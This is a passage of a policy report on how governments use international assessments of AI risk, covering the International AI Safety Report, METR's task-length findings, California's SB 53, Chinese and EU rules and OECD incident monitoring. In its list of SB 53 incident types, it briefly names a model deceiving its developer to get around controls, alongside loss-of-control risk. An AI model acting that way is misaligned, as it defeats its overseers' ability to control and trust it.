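AI capabilities change faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The EU has already faced a version of this dilemma. Its AI Act uses a threshold for the computing power used to train a model to help decide which developers must manage systemic risks. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's results by using more computing power when it answers a question, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. The EU could have avoided this weakness by waiting, but it would have had no such rules in the meantime.

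A report can ease the dilemma by showing governments what the existing evidence supports, but it takes time to write. The February 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025. It states that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Reliably here means about 80 per cent of the time. At a 50 per cent success rate, the best systems managed tasks of just over two hours. The estimates draw on research by METR, an American non-profit evaluator, which found that the length of tasks agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months.

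In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50 per cent success rate. This is roughly thirteen times the two-hour figure from about a year earlier, which is a fairer comparison than the half-hour figure because the latter is for a higher success rate. The comparison is still imperfect, because METR measured the newer models on a new and harder set of tasks. Both sets also leave out much of what makes real work difficult, so neither figure means that a model can replace a programmer for that length of time.

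If the seven-month doubling had continued from December 2025, the two-hour figure would have reached six or seven hours by November 2026. METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A minister who projected the report's trend forward would therefore have expected about a quarter of what METR measured, though the change of tasks may account for some of the gap.

The chapter on cyberattacks became outdated even faster. The International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. About two months after its publication, Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in some of its attempts.

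In his foreword to the report's first Key Update, which the UK government published in October 2025, Bengio wrote that the field was moving too quickly for "a single yearly publication" and that significant changes could occur within months, sometimes weeks. The first update covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight of AI. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

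These shorter reports were a sensible but partial remedy. Both came out in the four months before the second edition, so governments had no update for most of the time between editions. Shorter reports also save time only on writing and review, since they can't cover a test until someone has run and published it.

### What synthesis adds

Several tests together can lead to a conclusion that none of them supports alone. Uplift studies, for example, compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Earlier studies by OpenAI and RAND, an American research institute, found little or no benefit from AI for tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's 2025 study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on substitute tasks, compared with using only the internet.

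A government that read only RAND's study might have concluded that the risk was small, while Anthropic's alone might have alarmed it. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and explain why the studies may differ. The earlier ones tested weaker models and had few participants, who may not have been typical of the people of concern. They add that larger studies need to confirm the newer results. This assessment is more useful to a minister than any of the three results alone, even though two of the three come from companies that sell the models.

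The International AI Safety Report also states how confident its writers are. Security companies reported large increases in several kinds of cyberattack, but the increases do not show how much AI contributed. After comparing the companies' reports with evidence of how attackers used AI, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had "very likely" contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes. For data theft, including ransomware, they judged AI's contribution to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. Microsoft, one of the companies they cite, had suggested only that the rise in identity-based attacks "may reflect" greater use of AI.

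The International AI Safety Report describes a disagreement about loss of control that current tests cannot settle. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Testing mainly provides evidence about abilities and behaviour. Deployment depends on how much access and authority organisations give to AI systems, for example in power grids or banks, and a European government can investigate that in its own country without testing a frontier model.

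## What governments did with the International AI Safety Report

California made the clearest use of the International AI Safety Report of any government. Experts advising its governor built on the report, and a legislative committee cited it while preparing a law on frontier AI developers. The US federal government declined to back the second edition. Evidence of the report's influence on Chinese and EU rules is weaker. European governments got little credit for the report in any of these places.

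### The United States declines to back the second edition

Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce, was on the July 2025 list of nominees to the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. The February 2026 edition lists no American nominee, and Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. He said that American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. Nominees only comment on drafts, so in practice declining to sign meant keeping the US off the list.

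The US government has given no public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. The government may have objected to the content, or it may have been retreating more widely from international agreements. The US left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. At the AI summit in New Delhi the next month, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Common Dreams, 2026). His remark fits a wider retreat better than an objection to the content, but he was speaking about governance, and the International AI Safety Report recommends no policies. The change of president in January 2025 cannot fully explain the decision, because Donald Trump had been in office for more than five months when the list with Warren's name came out.

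The US withdrawal probably had little effect on the report's content. American institutions still employed a third of the writing team, and American companies still reviewed the draft. The report did not depend on US support, although Bengio said a wider global consensus would be better. The main loss was political, because federal officials now have less reason to treat the findings as partly their own government's work.

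Washington's refusal also suggests that endorsing an assessment can have disadvantages for a government, since it would otherwise have had little reason to refuse.

### California

At a July 2026 meeting held by two think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, participants linked the incident-reporting provisions of California's SB 53 to the International AI Safety Report. Tanner and colleagues' summary of the meeting also mentions the state's own frontier AI report as a source. The participants spoke anonymously, so readers cannot tell who made the connection or how they knew, but the documents behind the law are public.

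In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, and wrote that any California approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked three academic leaders to advise him, much as Haas described politicians turning to specialists when they face an unfamiliar problem. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025 and states that it "build[s] directly upon" the first full edition of the international report. It uses that edition's definition of artificial general intelligence, its account of the evidence dilemma and its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

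They also went beyond the International AI Safety Report, which makes no recommendations, by arguing that policy should help to produce evidence about AI risks where governments lack it. This led them to explore public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the international report in at least eight footnotes of *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill for a hearing that September. The committee also listed the report's three risk categories and quoted its passage on the evidence dilemma. But the committee's description of malicious risks matches the paraphrase in the California report by Bommasani and colleagues almost word for word, including the term "foundation models" where Bengio's team normally writes "general-purpose AI". So the committee probably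 took some of the international report's ideas from the California one.

The law itself shows weaker signs of the international report's influence. According to Bommasani and colleagues, that report found growing but unclear evidence for large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), warns of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and then lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in the same order. The legislators left out jobs and the whole category of systemic risks. Their findings name the California report but not the international one.

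The incident-reporting provisions are further removed from the international report. They cover four types of incident:

- tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), if this leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

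These are not the international report's three categories. The California group recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from others. The claim made at the July meeting is right, but only indirectly, because the international report helped to describe the problem and Californians designed the solution.

Many of SB 53's other features have different origins. SB 1047, which predated the first full edition of the international report, already included whistleblower protections, a public computing cluster and a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Legislators then weakened SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, dropping a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

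The California experts also needed newer evidence than the international report, published in January 2025, could provide. By June they were citing later documents from three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to argue that evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown. For example, they cited OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. This gives some support to the view that assessment and testing are complements, since the experts used the report to organise the subject and the developers' recent test results to justify treating it as urgent.

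The two reports also had people in common. Bengio reviewed a draft of the California report, and its two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, later joined the Writing Group for the second international edition. Such connections are common in a small field, and the borrowing was still real. But the California case shows researchers carrying ideas between projects they took part in, more than a distant government deferring to an international panel.

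### China

Participants at the July meeting also said that the report's three risk categories appear in Chinese AI law. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the fact that China has no general AI statute. Its legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft is public, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

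China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, and the change took effect in January 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes the article as a general clause under which the government will improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. The Legal 500 adds that it sets no detailed compliance obligations. A clause this general is unlikely to contain a three-part classification of AI risks.

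The participants may have had China's technical standards in mind. In September 2025, the country's most influential AI standards body released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an update of a 2024 document (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The framework divides risks into inherent, application and derivative types (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*), which roughly correspond to flaws in the technology, problems in its use and wider effects on society. The international report's categories are similar in places, but the Chinese drafters could easily have arrived at theirs independently, because this is a natural way to sort the risks of almost any technology.

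The report more plausibly influenced Chinese thinking on loss of control. China Briefing reports that version 2.0 added this risk to the standards body's list, and Sheehan and Singer also found growing concern about it. The update came eight months after the first full international edition, and China had a nominee on the advisory panel, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the idea could have come from the report. But Chinese researchers were also reading American laboratories' publications and doing their own work on the subject, so the timing alone does not show that the report led to the addition.

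Chinese accounts of the framework point to other international influences. A China Daily commentator described version 2.0 as a further move towards international norms, but his examples were "trustworthy AI" and "AI for good", which are much broader than anything specific to Bengio's report.

Governments also influenced the report. When the second edition came out, China Daily reported that the assessment had highlighted China's framework for its guidance on classifying and responding to risks. China thus gained recognition by producing something for the report's writers to discuss. European governments could do the same with their own standards or studies of AI in use, without a larger share of the authors.

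### The EU's own rules

Within the EU, the report's influence is most likely to be found in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks in particular that developers of the most capable models should assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The International AI Safety Report covers similar risks, with sections on biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, loss of control, and influence and manipulation.

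Several people worked on both the report and the Code. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code, and Daniel Privitera, who advised him on planning the 2026 edition of the report, was a vice-chair of that group. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser on the 2026 edition, chaired another group. Her two vice-chairs contributed to the California report, Markus Anderljung as a reviewer and Anka Reuel as a member of the writing and editing group.

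The similar lists of risks do not prove that the drafters of the Code took theirs from the report. The AI Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims, already mentioned weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of human control. The European Parliament approved the Act two months before the interim report appeared in May 2024. The drafters could have started from the law, from the report or from the earlier debates behind both. The question is harder to answer because Bengio and Privitera worked on both documents and could have given the Commission the same advice without the report.

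The Commission also published guidelines in July 2025, but these mainly explain which models and companies the Act's obligations cover, and the report is of limited help with that legal question.

Even if the report did shape the Code, this would show the EU accepting an international panel's judgement, which is not evidence that other governments accept the EU's. The Code could still extend the panel's influence abroad, because American developers must comply with the AI Act to sell their models in the EU, and a finding that enters the Code can affect how they manage risks. That effect depends on the EU's market and legal powers, which it would have even if no Europeans had helped write the report.

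### Summit declarations

Governments could support the report without supporting a summit declaration. The US and the UK refused to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025. But the UK continued to fund and organise the report, which it had commissioned, and the panel list included an American nominee five months later.

In New Delhi a year later, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said he was trying to get as many countries as possible to endorse the declaration and hoped for more than 80, according to Common Dreams. Negotiators who want that many signatures tend to choose wording that few governments could object to, so a sentence welcoming the report would be weak evidence of its influence. A commitment based on one of the report's findings would be stronger evidence if some governments had initially resisted it.

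In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published when the second edition came out, Bengio said that he did not expect treaties to emerge from the New Delhi summit but that summits helped with informal coordination. This kind of influence may be real, but it is hard to trace because officials rarely record which document changed their minds. The report also now had to compete for their attention with the UN's own scientific panel. In his speech in New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the UN's work to put science at the centre of cooperation on AI began with that panel.

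### Who gets the credit

Those who used the report in California mostly credited its Chair and an international group of experts. Bommasani and colleagues described it as led by Bengio with 96 experts, and mentioned the EU only as one of the bodies that nominated the advisory panel. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection credited Bengio and nearly 100 experts "from 30 countries". Its footnote gives the Paris meeting's official title, the AI Action Summit, but does not mention France. Neither description mentions that the UK commissioned the report.

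The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced the second edition from Montreal. The announcement named the UK as the commissioning government and quoted British and Indian ministers, while the EU again appeared only as a nominating body. Governments can also claim credit at home. Australia's official web page for the report names the Australian panel member and four Australian organisations that contributed. An EU member state could do the same, but this would mainly affect its reputation with its own citizens.

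California legislators named the EU as a source of ideas when they drew on its legislation, but not when they used the scientific report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 drew inspiration from SB 1047, the California report and the EU AI Act. The California experts had pointed to the Act's use of a computing threshold alongside other measures that regulators can consider. The legislators' threshold, however, is ten times higher than the EU's.

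There is a good case that credit matters less than results. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Officials in Brussels and Berlin can read this for free. If European researchers helped bring about the law, Europeans benefit whether or not anyone in California credits them. The report may even have been easier to use because it had no national label, although the committee's willingness to cite the AI Act suggests that a European label would have done little harm there.

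Researchers and officials in this field often know who wrote what, so an American official might call Carina Prunkl at Inria for advice even if no legislator has heard of her. But the official would be consulting Prunkl rather than the French government, and France would gain diplomatic standing only if the connection also benefited French officials.

Europeans helped to write the report that informed California's case for collecting information on AI safety incidents, but SB 53 gives their governments no right to see that information. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It exempts these incident reports from public-records requests and allows state officials to share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and relevant state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.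 Unless California makes a separate arrangement, European regulators will have to rely on an annual summary that omits the developers' names, first due in 2027.

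## The OECD's work on AI risk

France and Canada proposed an international scientific panel on AI in 2018, five years before the Bletchley Park summit that led to the International AI Safety Report. The United States resisted the plan but joined a weaker version in 2020. That version merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. The OECD now publishes incident counts, capability ratings, scenarios and definitions, but it does not test models. The OECD's clearest influence on law is a definition that EU legislators copied almost word for word, although some of the wording had appeared in EU drafts first.

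### The panel that France and Canada proposed

President Emmanuel Macron proposed the panel in March 2018, when he released France's AI strategy, and modelled it on the UN's climate panel. United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence* supported the idea on the grounds that AI, like the climate, was so complex and uncertain that governments needed a common base of facts. In June, France and Canada called for an "international study group" in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and in December they announced its mandate at a G7 conference in Montreal.

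Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the International Panel on AI would write reports and assessments at its members' request, covering the whole field from technical advances to geopolitics. The suggested themes included privacy, trust, human rights and the future of work. None concerned dangerous capabilities such as hacking or weapons design, so the panel would probably have started with subjects close to those that the 2026 International AI Safety Report left out.

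By May 2019 Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK, India, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest in the group, but the US had not. White House officials feared that it would damage American technology firms, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020), even though it could not regulate companies and its recommendations would not be binding. The plan also met opposition in Europe's policy debate, where Chivot's *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"* argued that it would set back global cooperation. By early 2020 its backers had renamed it the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* described the US as the only G7 country still outside.

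The United States reversed its position in May 2020 and joined the G7's artificial intelligence group. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, said that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology", as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020) reported. The French digital minister, Cédric O, had already warned the Americans that staying out would help China, and that argument seems to have worked better than any appeal to science. Six years later, in New Delhi, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

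Fifteen founding members, including the EU, France, Germany, Italy and Slovenia, launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in June 2020. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* called the launch the result of two years of work by French and Canadian diplomats. The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat, and centres in Paris and Montreal supported working groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. In July 2024 the partnership's members and the OECD combined their AI work under the GPAI name.

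The main loss was the regular assessment of the whole field. GPAI's working groups ran separate projects, and since the merger governments have mainly used GPAI to discuss and approve papers drafted by OECD staff. France and Canada also lost their claim to have founded the main scientific body on AI. When governments returned to the idea in 2023, the UK commissioned the report. However, the original panel might have been less independent than Bengio's team, because its members would have chosen the topics.

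### How the OECD works

The OECD had 38 members at the start of 2026, and 22 of them (58 per cent) were EU member states. The other five EU states, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania, were not members. The EU majority cannot outvote the other members, because the OECD adopts its formal decisions and recommendations by consensus and any member can block them. The European Commission takes part in the OECD's work under a protocol to the founding convention and can argue for wording in committees, but it has no vote in the governing Council. GPAI has a wider membership, which reached 46 countries in February 2026 when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined.

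OECD members pay for its core budget roughly in proportion to the size of their economies, so the US pays the most. Governments and foundations add money for particular projects. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, based in the US, supports the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which processes its data on Microsoft's cloud service.

Americans and Europeans have shared the leadership of the incident work. The expert group behind *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out the common form for incident reports, had four co-chairs. Irina Orssich came from the European Commission and Marko Grobelnik from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. The other two worked for the US standards agency NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI. The paper names 44 contributing experts, of whom 13 worked for EU institutions, EU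 governments or organisations based in the EU, and about as many for American ones.

Many people had a chance to object to that paper before it was approved. The expert group discussed drafts at four meetings in 2024, a working party of government delegates discussed the text in June, and GPAI discussed it in November before approving it in writing on 13 December. Other OECD papers carry less authority. The scenarios for 2030, for example, appeared as a working paper with a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

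The OECD is based in Europe and most of its members are European, but it does not act on Europe's behalf. EU member states can propose experts and wording, but a formal text also needs American and Japanese consent. This requirement limits what Europeans can achieve there, but it also makes the resulting text more useful abroad, because an American official can accept OECD wording without appearing to accept a rule from Brussels.

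### Counting incidents from the news

Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that media-reported AI incidents and hazards had risen from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025 (Digital Watch, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, 2026). The figures come from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database that the OECD updates daily.

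The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, legal rights or property, or to critical infrastructure, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The figure of 324 includes hazards, so it covers some cases in which no harm occurred.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how an event enters the database:

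1. Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same event. The OECD retrieves the groups with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The models then label the individual articles, and the majority decides. If two of three articles about an "incident" describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
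4. Another OpenAI model writes a summary and records details such as the country and type of harm. It also compares the event with the ten most similar entries, to avoid counting the same event twice.

On the same page, the OECD gives two different daily averages for incidents and hazards, about 10 and about 30. Only the first fits Cormann's figure of 324 a month. The OECD also warns that it does not independently verify the news reports.

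The database had about 19,672 entries on 6 December 2026, according to the OECD's *AIM* page. Of the 17 most recent, eight were hazards. One recorded a warning by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, that AI could cause human extinction, and another recorded a fund that the cryptocurrency company Binance had set up to prepare for AI attacks on encryption. Two entries a day apart covered warnings by the head of Britain's MI6 about Russian disinformation. They spell her name differently and probably describe the same remarks. The incidents are also uneven. In one, bank staff in Taiwan stopped an elderly man from sending money to a fraudster who had used AI-generated pictures. The model labelled this an incident, although a scam that caused no loss looks more like a hazard under the OECD's definition.

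Errors like these would matter less for the trend if their share stayed constant, but the OECD replaced its older machine-learning techniques with a new method in November 2024, near the end of the period Cormann described. Staff have been relabelling the earlier entries with the new method, and until they finish, some of the rise may come from the switch.

A larger problem is that a count of news reports depends on how likely people are to report an incident, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Only the last shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use. Reported incidents rose about 3.5-fold between 2022 and 2025. If use of AI had grown fivefold and reporting habits had stayed the same, the harm per use would have fallen by 30 per cent. The 2022 baseline is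 also unusually low, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November that year.

The OECD's own data support the same conclusion. The monitor's developers reported in *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) that incidents had stayed stable as a share of all AI-related news events, and according to the monitor's current website, the share has fallen. So most of the rise Cormann described probably reflects the growth of AI news. But the share does not measure danger either, since it divides harmful events by the amount of AI news rather than by how much AI is used.

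Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow question, such as how many conversations about self-harm between American users and chatbots go badly each year. Analysts would estimate the harm and the amount of use separately, and decline to answer if the evidence was too weak. The researchers found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 in a different incident database. The 2024 entries represented two cases of harm, but the 2025 entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000, because a few described problems affecting many users. Counting entries would have shown only a sixfold rise.

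News reports also favour sudden harms over gradual ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on the OECD's monitor and two other databases. It warns that all three rely mainly on English-language sources and probably undercount harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Language may be a smaller problem for the OECD's monitor than for the others, since its latest entries include events in Italy, Bulgaria, Hungary and Vietnam. The bias towards sudden harms is harder to fix, because journalists need an event to report.

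The monitor is more useful for finding cases than for measuring risk. An Italian regulator dealing with students who make fake explicit images of classmates can find similar cases in other countries without access to any developer's data. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and compares how much coverage each received, a more modest use of the data than Cormann's. The data include what happens inside AI companies before a release only if a company or a journalist makes it public.

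### A common form for incident reports

Better figures would require people to report incidents directly and in a comparable way. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible questions from four sources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its product-recall portal, its incident monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept the questions that appeared in at least three of the four and added some that supplied essential details. The final list has 29 questions, seven of them mandatory, including one that asks for a description of the incident.

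The form leaves governments free to decide who must report and what happens after a report. Perset and colleagues argued for agreeing on the form early, because aligning national systems after governments had built them would be expensive. They also planned to let the public submit reports to the monitor, which would test the form in practice. The OECD's methodology page still lists public submission as under development.

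The EU could benefit from a common form because its AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. Reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and those on the most capable general-purpose models go to the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish these reports. California's law also keeps incident reports confidential. Even with identical forms, EU and Californian authorities would still need permission to share reports with each other.

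### Rating AI against human abilities

The OECD, known for PISA, its international comparison of 15-year-olds' school skills, has applied a similar approach to machines. Its AI Capability Indicators rate AI on nine human abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The OECD developed them over five years with more than 50 outside experts and published a trial version in 2025. Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the technical report, and another 25 reviewed them.

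Each level describes what a system can do accurately and consistently. The experts placed current AI on the scale by comparing these descriptions with published test results. They rated it 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory. They rated it 2 for problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (judging one's own reasoning), physical manipulation and robotic intelligence.

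These ratings are the OECD's nearest equivalent to testing, but the experts interpreted other people's results and did not run the models themselves. The OECD acknowledges that good tests for the higher levels often do not exist yet. The ratings may still help officials, who can understand "level 2 of 5 in problem solving" more easily than a score on a technical benchmark.

The ratings cover systems released up to the end of 2024 and were already old when they appeared. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains that the team left reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 for the next edition. These models work through a problem step by step before answering, and improved most in mathematics and programming. In 2025, the year the OECD published a problem-solving rating of 2, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

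The indicators also have little to do with the most serious risks from frontier models. None of the nine scales measures hacking, help with biological weapons or evading human control, because the OECD designed them mainly to study work and education. It has since used them to compare AI with the requirements of different occupations, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. European governments can use them to learn which jobs may change, but not whether a particular model is safe to release.

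### Four scenarios for 2030

In February 2026 the OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which sets out four scenarios for AI progress that the International AI Safety Report also drew on. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts and extended existing trends. The experts included Bengio, two people working in the EU, at Linköping and Dublin, and three in the UK, one of them at AISI.

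For each scenario, the OECD team estimated the longest tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that AI could complete at least half the time by mid-2030. They also gave hypothetical ratings on the capability indicators.

| | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about task length | Doubles once, then levels off | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Keeps doubling at the same rate | Each doubling is 10% faster |
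| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Using websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over a month |
| Simulated robotics | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| Problem-solving rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation rating | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios, and they did not assign probabilities. The experts mostly expected an outcome between "slows" and "continues", but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. This account of their uncertainty is honest but difficult for a finance minister to use, because the best policy for a plateau may be a poor one for machines that match people at most mental work.

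Newer evidence has narrowed the range for software. Within about nine months of the OECD's publication, tests by METR, an American evaluator, had passed its lowest scenario. METR measured a task length of 27 hours in November 2026, nearly seven times what the "stalls" scenario allowed for 2030. The days in the table appear to be 24-hour days, since doubling a starting point of just over two hours eight times gives about 24 of them. On that reading, public models were more than halfway to the "slows" figure with over three years to go. If task length keeps doubling at METR's latest rate, it will reach the "continues" figure in early 2028. This comparison is also rough because METR changed its tasks, and progress in robotics could still be slow.

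### Future risks and thresholds

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures had already tried to decide which long-term risks deserve the most attention. In August 2023, it surveyed its members on 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). After further research and discussion, the group had 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to the OECD's record of a later meeting (2024). It then chose ten of each for a report, which JD Supra's *AI Watch* dates to 14 November 2024.

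The priority risks ranged from AI-assisted cyberattacks to the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. The list can help governments without their own specialists by showing what a group of informed people worries about, but it does not measure how likely each risk is. The survey collected opinions, so a different group might have chosen a different ten risks.

A threshold sets a point at which a developer or government has to act. In July 2024 the OECD opened a public consultation on thresholds for advanced AI and asked, among other things, whether the computing power used in training was a suitable basis for them. The consultation did not set a numerical threshold, and legislators in the EU and California chose their own.

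Thresholds based on computing power are easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A threshold based on capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, would be closer to what governments care about, but applying it requires testing the model. The OECD could help its members agree on where to set such a threshold, but they would need AISI, CAISI, the AI Office or the developers themselves to apply it.

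### The definition in the AI Act

The OECD and the EU spent about five years revising definitions of an AI system that had much in common. Four versions show how the wording changed:

| | OECD, May 2019 | Commission proposal, April 2021 | OECD, November 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Machine-based system | Software using listed techniques | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
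| Its objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Infers how to produce outputs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs include content | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May adapt after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |

The EU then drew on the OECD's revised definition for the AI Act. The OECD's Council had adopted the revision on 8 November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act. The Act's definition repeats most of the OECD's main sentence and moves the OECD's points about autonomy and adaptiveness into that sentence. According to the Act's recitals, the definition should closely match the work of international organisations to provide legal certainty and encourage wide acceptance.

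Earlier, the EU and the OECD had each adopted wording that the other used first. The Commission's 2021 proposal used the OECD's 2019 phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives" but added content to the list of outputs. The OECD made the same addition two years later, after ChatGPT had made generated text familiar. EU governments included the idea of inference in their negotiating text of December 2022. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 used the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" five months before the OECD adopted it.

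This does not prove that the OECD took all three changes from the EU. Its earlier explanations of AI had discussed inference, and members of the Parliament may have seen drafts of the OECD's revision. Some officials and experts took part in both discussions. Most likely, each side borrowed from the other until the OECD produced wording that the EU could put into law.

California's SB 53 also draws on the OECD's wording, defining an AI model as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs. Companies therefore face similar basic definitions in the EU and California, which benefits the EU in practice even if California's legislators thought of the wording as the OECD's.

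The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best evidence from its AI work that Europeans can influence an agreed international text without testing models. They had wording to offer and seats in the committees, and other members had a reason to accept a compromise. But part of that reason was probably the coming AI Act. American and Japanese companies would have to follow the EU's definition in the European market whatever the OECD decided, so their governments had an interest in making the two match. A definition was also easier to agree on than a finding about risk, because the OECD's members could settle what counts as an AI system without agreeing on whether any particular system was dangerous.

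## The Hiroshima process reporting framework

By the end of November 2026, 44 organisations had filled in an OECD questionnaire about how they manage AI risks and allowed the OECD to publish their answers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among them, but Mistral, Meta and xAI were not. The G7 uses the questionnaire to monitor its voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. Italy and France did much to create and promote it, but it gives their officials little information that is not public. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

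### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October they agreed on guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. According to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the full package also included an OECD report on generative AI, principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, and joint projects.

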